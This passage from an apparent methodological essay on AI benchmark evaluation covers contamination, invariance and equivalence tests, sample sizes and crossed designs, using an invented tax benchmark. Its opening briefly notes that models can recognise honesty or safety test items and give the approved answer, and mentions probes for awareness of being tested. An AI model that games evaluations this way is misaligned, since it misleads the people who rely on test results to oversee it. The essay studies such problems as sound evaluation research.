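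The problem with questionnaires should mainly affect tests of values, personality and safety. Recognising that an item tests honesty is enough for a model to identify the answer people would approve of, but a model that recognises an algebra item still has to solve the equation.

Researchers use the same type of probe to study refusal and truthfulness, so the choice of prompt could affect those results too. Noël's check with meaningless directions gave similar results for refusal. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and awareness of being tested, only three probes clearly beat the meaningless directions. The exact figures depend on the model family.

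Deliberate contamination usually involves more exposure to test items than accidental contamination does. Experiments that train models directly on test items show what effects contamination can have and which checks can miss it, but not how much it has raised the scores of ordinary models.

None of these cases shows how common shared artefacts are, because researchers looked for them where they already suspected a problem. Xiao and Cheng came closest to a broader survey, testing 47 public models on four benchmarks. The ranking on the original items correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on new items. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed signs of unusual contamination in both comparisons.

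This is good evidence that contamination did not greatly distort the order of those models, which date from 2024 or earlier. Xiao and Cheng also conclude that contamination inflated the models' scores by similar amounts, but their method can't establish this. It compares each model with the others, so it would give the same result if none of them were contaminated.

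## How to design an invariance test that could fail

To avoid a blind spot like the one in Xiao and Cheng's comparison, an evaluator has to decide before running the test which result would count against the claim. The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the construct and the rival explanations for a high score.
2. Choose splits on which at least one rival predicts a gap.
3. Cross source, format and date, so that they don't all change together.
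4. Fix how large a gap would matter before seeing any scores.
5. Add some changes that should break the score and some that should leave it alone.

### Rivals and the gaps they predict

TaxCase is an invented benchmark whose developer wants to measure how well a model applies a tax rule to a described case. Every question states the rule, so remembering tax law is not part of the construct. If the developer wanted to measure a tax adviser's skill instead, knowledge of the law would be part of the construct, and lower scores on recent, little-known rules would be a finding about the model rather than a fault in the test.

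| Rival explanation for a high score | Comparison on which it predicts a gap |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the questions | Published questions against private ones |
| It read commentary on the court cases behind the questions | Cases from before and after its training cutoff |
| It has practised many questions with the same structure | Original questions against versions with new amounts or an irrelevant fact |
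| The options reveal the answer | The same questions with and without options |
| The judge favours its style | The same answers marked by an unrelated judge |
| It looks up the answers during the test | Runs with and without web access |

If every rival explanation also predicts stable scores across a split, testing that split can hardly change the odds between them. In the terms of Angulo and colleagues, keeping the questions private deals only with the first row. They also want evaluators to choose the altered versions before scoring. Otherwise an evaluator could keep trying alterations until the score held.

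### Crossed splits

If one split contains only old, human-written, multiple-choice questions and the other only new, model-written, open-ended ones, the three differences are confounded. A gap in scores could come from any of them, and no gap could mean that their effects cancel. A crossed design includes other combinations, such as new, human-written, multiple-choice questions, so that some comparisons change only one thing.

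Medical researchers use crossed designs to test two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that they usually plan for each treatment separately, averaging over patients who did and didn't receive the other. Benchmark researchers can likewise use one set of items to test whether scores depend on source and whether they depend on format.

These averages can mislead if the effects depend on each other, for example if memorised answers help only when the options are visible. To check for this with the same precision, the evaluator needs four times as many items, because the difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap when different items are spread evenly over four cells.

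### A non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

Suppose a model's accuracy is about 70% on two splits with 500 different items each. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{500}}=0.029$$

so the 95% interval extends about 5.7 points either way. If the observed gap is 2 points, the interval runs from −3.7 to 7.7. It includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gap of 7 points. If the true gap were 3 points, an ordinary significance test would miss it 82% of the time.

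Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which had inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result. He recommends two one-sided tests (TOST), a method from drug research, where companies have to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The evaluator states a margin, say 3 points, and tests the hypotheses that the true gap is at least +3 and that it is −3 or lower. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin.

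The same test can be done with a 90% interval for the score difference, which leaves 5% on each side. The splits pass if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points. With 500 items per split, the interval extends 4.8 points either way, so the splits could not pass even if their observed scores were identical.

A score gap can be statistically significant and still pass an invariance test if it is smaller than the margin the test allows. *NOLLI (2026)*, a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether scores in the two languages were within 10 points of each other. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed, although a paired test found statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

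### Setting the margin

Evaluators have justified their margins in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation (2026)* uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. NOLLI's 10-point margin matches the tolerance its developers used when they set the puzzles' difficulty.

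A benchmark's margin should depend on how people will use the scores. A margin of 10 points is too wide for someone choosing between models that are 2 points apart.

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the gap can make almost any result pass. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible".

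### How many items equivalence takes

The calculation needs an assumed true gap, and the most favourable assumption is zero. Let $p$ be the accuracy on both splits and $\Delta$ the margin. If the splits contain different items, the number of items required in each is

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{0.42\times(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.03^2}\approx 4{,}000$$

Here $\alpha$ is the 5% level of each one-sided test, and $\beta$ is the 20% chance of failing to show equivalence when it holds (80% power). When the true gap is zero, the observed gap can be either too high or too low to show equivalence, so each side gets half of the 20%.

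If the same items appear in both formats, only items whose two results disagree add noise. When the true gap is zero, their share $d$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. With 15% disagreement, about 1,400 items are enough.

| Design, for a 3-point margin at 80% power | True gap of 0 | True gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Different items, 70% accuracy | 4,000 per split | 6,500 per split |
| Same items in both formats, 15% of pairs disagree | 1,400 | 2,300 |
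| Same items in both formats, 28% of pairs disagree | 2,700 | 4,300 |

The 28% comes from Chandak and colleagues' comparison of two ways of scoring hard mathematics problems, so 15% may be optimistic for a change of format. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 1 point, it multiplies the number by about 16, because the distance between the gap and the margin shrinks from 2 points to 0.5. A benchmark with 500 different items in each split reaches 80% power only if the margin is at least about 8.5 points.

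Singh publishes similar item counts for compressed models, but they are too low. His formula uses $z_\beta$ although it assumes a true gap of zero, so the test has about 60% power instead of 80%. Lakens and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, both use $z_{\beta/2}$ in that case. For a typical compressed model on MMLU and a margin of 2 points, using $z_{\beta/2}$ raises the required number of items from Singh's 2,164 to about 3,000.

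Requiring equivalence on several splits also takes more items than requiring it on one. With three independent splits, each tested at 80% power, all three will pass only 51% of the time even when every true gap is zero.

All of these counts assume independent items. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks (2025)* found clusters of similar questions in every benchmark it examined. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how such clustering affects the variation in scores, using mathematics templates that each generate many variants. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

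A standard correction multiplies the number of items required by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74. With ten variants per template, the multiplier is 7.7, which raises a requirement of 4,000 items to about 31,000. Results on SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software repository were much less correlated, with a typical $\rho$ of about 0.03.

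Evaluators can use the paired test, which needs fewer items, only if they can match each item's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* had 5,000 results for each condition but had not linked them by item, so its equivalence test had to rely on three averages per condition. The database proposed in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* avoids this problem by storing each original item alongside the version the model received.

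### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A stable score might only mean that the measurement can't register a change. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts (2026)* compared internal designs of language models and included one that was expected to differ from the others. It did differ, which showed that the measurement could detect a difference.

On TaxCase, the evaluator could replace the rule in each question with one that leads to a different answer. A model that applies the stated rule should score well on the new answer key. If it still gives the old answers, it probably isn't using the rule. The evaluator could also delete the rule or the facts of the case, as in the partial-input controls for video questions.

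Renaming the taxpayer in a question or reordering the answer options should not change the score. If it changes the score by more than the margin, a gap of that size between the splits may have nothing to do with source or date. When a test drops some of the items, the evaluator can use matched random subsets to estimate how much the results would have changed if items had been dropped at random.

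The evaluator can also plant a leak by training a small open model on some of the old questions, then run that model through the whole procedure. If the comparison of old and new questions doesn't detect the leak, a stable result for other models is poor evidence that they hadn't seen the old questions.

### Whether to add items, prompts or runs

An evaluator with money for more testing can add items, wordings of the prompt or repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot study that varies all of them, followed by a breakdown of the variance. In a simplified version of his formula, the variance of an average score is

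$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{IP}^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{NVR}$$

for $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each combination. The four variances describe differences between items, differences between wordings, wordings that help on some items more than others, and chance differences between runs. Suppose a pilot study estimates them at 0.15, 0.0004, 0.02 and 0.04. The table shows what an evaluator gets for tripling the number of model calls.

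| Design | Model calls | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording, one run | 500 | 2.9 points |
| Three runs instead of one | 1,500 | 2.8 points |
| 1,500 items instead of 500 | 1,500 | 2.3 points |
| Three wordings instead of one | 1,500 | 2.2 points |

With one wording, the standard error of a single score cannot fall below 2 points, however many items the evaluator adds. If both splits use the same wordings, an effect that raises both scores equally cancels out of the gap between them. An evaluator who wants to measure the gap precisely should therefore break down the variance of the gap itself.

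The best way to spend a testing budget differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, Messing attributes 72.2% of the variance to differences between items within a subject and only 2.7% to the prompts, so adding items is the best first step. Spending the budget on three runs of each question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the allocation he recommends. On a safety benchmark where language models grade the answers, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' interactions with items and prompts accounted for another 29%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

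The variance breakdown depends on which prompts the evaluator counts as equivalent. Messing excluded one MMLU prompt because it didn't ask for a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Marking those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

The breakdown doesn't reveal a shared artefact, and Messing himself says that it can't show whether the items represent the construct.

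### Why ten models may count as two

An evaluator who finds no gap for any of ten models might conclude that the benchmark is invariant for AI models in general. But if the models are related, they may share the same weaknesses and the same luck with the items. If the gaps of any two models correlate at $r$, the average over $M$ models is only as precise as an average over

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}$$

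independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on a public leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so testing the leading model from each company doesn't provide fully independent evidence. (Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both find the right answer would then count as making the same error.)

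The evaluator has to estimate $r$ from the gaps, because these agreement rates are not values of $r$. A simple precaution is to test several unrelated model families and report each model's gap separately. If the claim concerns only one model, the evaluator needs to test only that model, and the precision depends on the items.

### Repairing a confounded benchmark

Suppose TaxCase consists of old multiple-choice questions written by people and new open-ended questions written by a language model. An AI model scores 70% on both sets, and there are enough items to show equivalence within 3 points. The developer can't conclude that the model didn't memorise the old questions, that the options don't help, or that it makes no difference who wrote the questions. These effects could cancel out if memorisation adds 5 points and the options add 10 to the score on the old questions, but the questions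 written by a language model are 15 points easier.

The developer can repair the benchmark by removing the options from the old questions, adding options to the new ones, and commissioning new human-written questions in both formats. With the effects just described, the expected scores would be as follows.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, old | 70% (original) | 60% |
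| Human-written, new | 65% | 55% |
| Model-written, new | 80% | 70% (original) |

The original cells are now the ends of a chain in which each step changes only one thing. Removing the answer options from the old questions lowers the score from 70% to 60%. Switching to new human-written questions lowers it to 55%, and switching from those to model-written questions raises it to 70%. This chain needs only two of the added cells, the old and new open-ended human-written questions. The other two added cells show whether the options help as much on new questions as on old ones.

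Detecting these gaps takes fewer questions than showing they don't exist. With about 1,500 independent questions in each set, a test would have 80% power to detect the 5-point drop between old and new human-written questions.

Not every question works in both formats. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training (2026)*, four language models judged whether each multiple-choice question had a unique answer, made sense without its options and could be marked automatically. The researchers kept only the questions that at least three models approved. Converting open-ended questions to multiple choice requires new wrong options, which may introduce clues to the answer, so the developer should also test the model on the options alone.

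The added cells show which change affects the score, but not why. A model might score lower on new human-written questions because they are harder or because it memorised the old ones. Testing a model whose training data ended before the old questions appeared would help distinguish these explanations, since it should lose points only if the new questions are harder.

The higher score on model-written questions could also be specific to the model that wrote them. Results from one source can be a poor guide to results from others. Qiu found that when all 40 tasks in a SWE-bench sample came from one repository, intervals based on resampling repositories almost never contained the full benchmark's score, because there was only one repository to resample. The developer therefore needs questions from several language models and several groups of people.

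The crossed design lacks old model-written questions, and these can't be created now. Unless the developer finds some that were already public, the design can't show whether memory would help as much on model-written questions.

### Possible results

The table assumes a margin fixed in advance. The gap is small enough if its 90% interval lies entirely within that margin, and it differs from zero if its 95% interval excludes zero.

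| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 90% interval within the margin, on a split where a rival predicts a gap | Evidence against that rival, but not against artefacts that affect both splits alike |
| 90% interval within the margin, but every rival also predicts stability | The score carries over to similar items, with almost no evidence about the construct |
| 90% interval within the margin and 95% interval excludes zero | A real difference, too small to matter for the stated use |
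| 90% interval extends beyond the margin and 95% interval includes zero | No conclusion without more items or a paired design |
| 90% interval extends beyond the margin and 95% interval excludes zero | The splits differ, possibly by enough to matter, and crossed cells can show which change is responsible |
| All models lose a similar amount on an ability scale | Probably harder items, or an artefact that helped all the models equally. Rankings may carry over, but scores don't |
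| Only some models lose points on new items | Those models probably memorised or overfitted to the old items, if the two sets test the same skills |
| The score stays high without information the task requires | The model gets many points in some other way, even if the splits agree |
| A harmless change moves the score beyond the margin | The claim holds only for the wording or harness tested |
| The test misses an artefact that the evaluator planted | A stable score is no evidence against artefacts of that kind and size |
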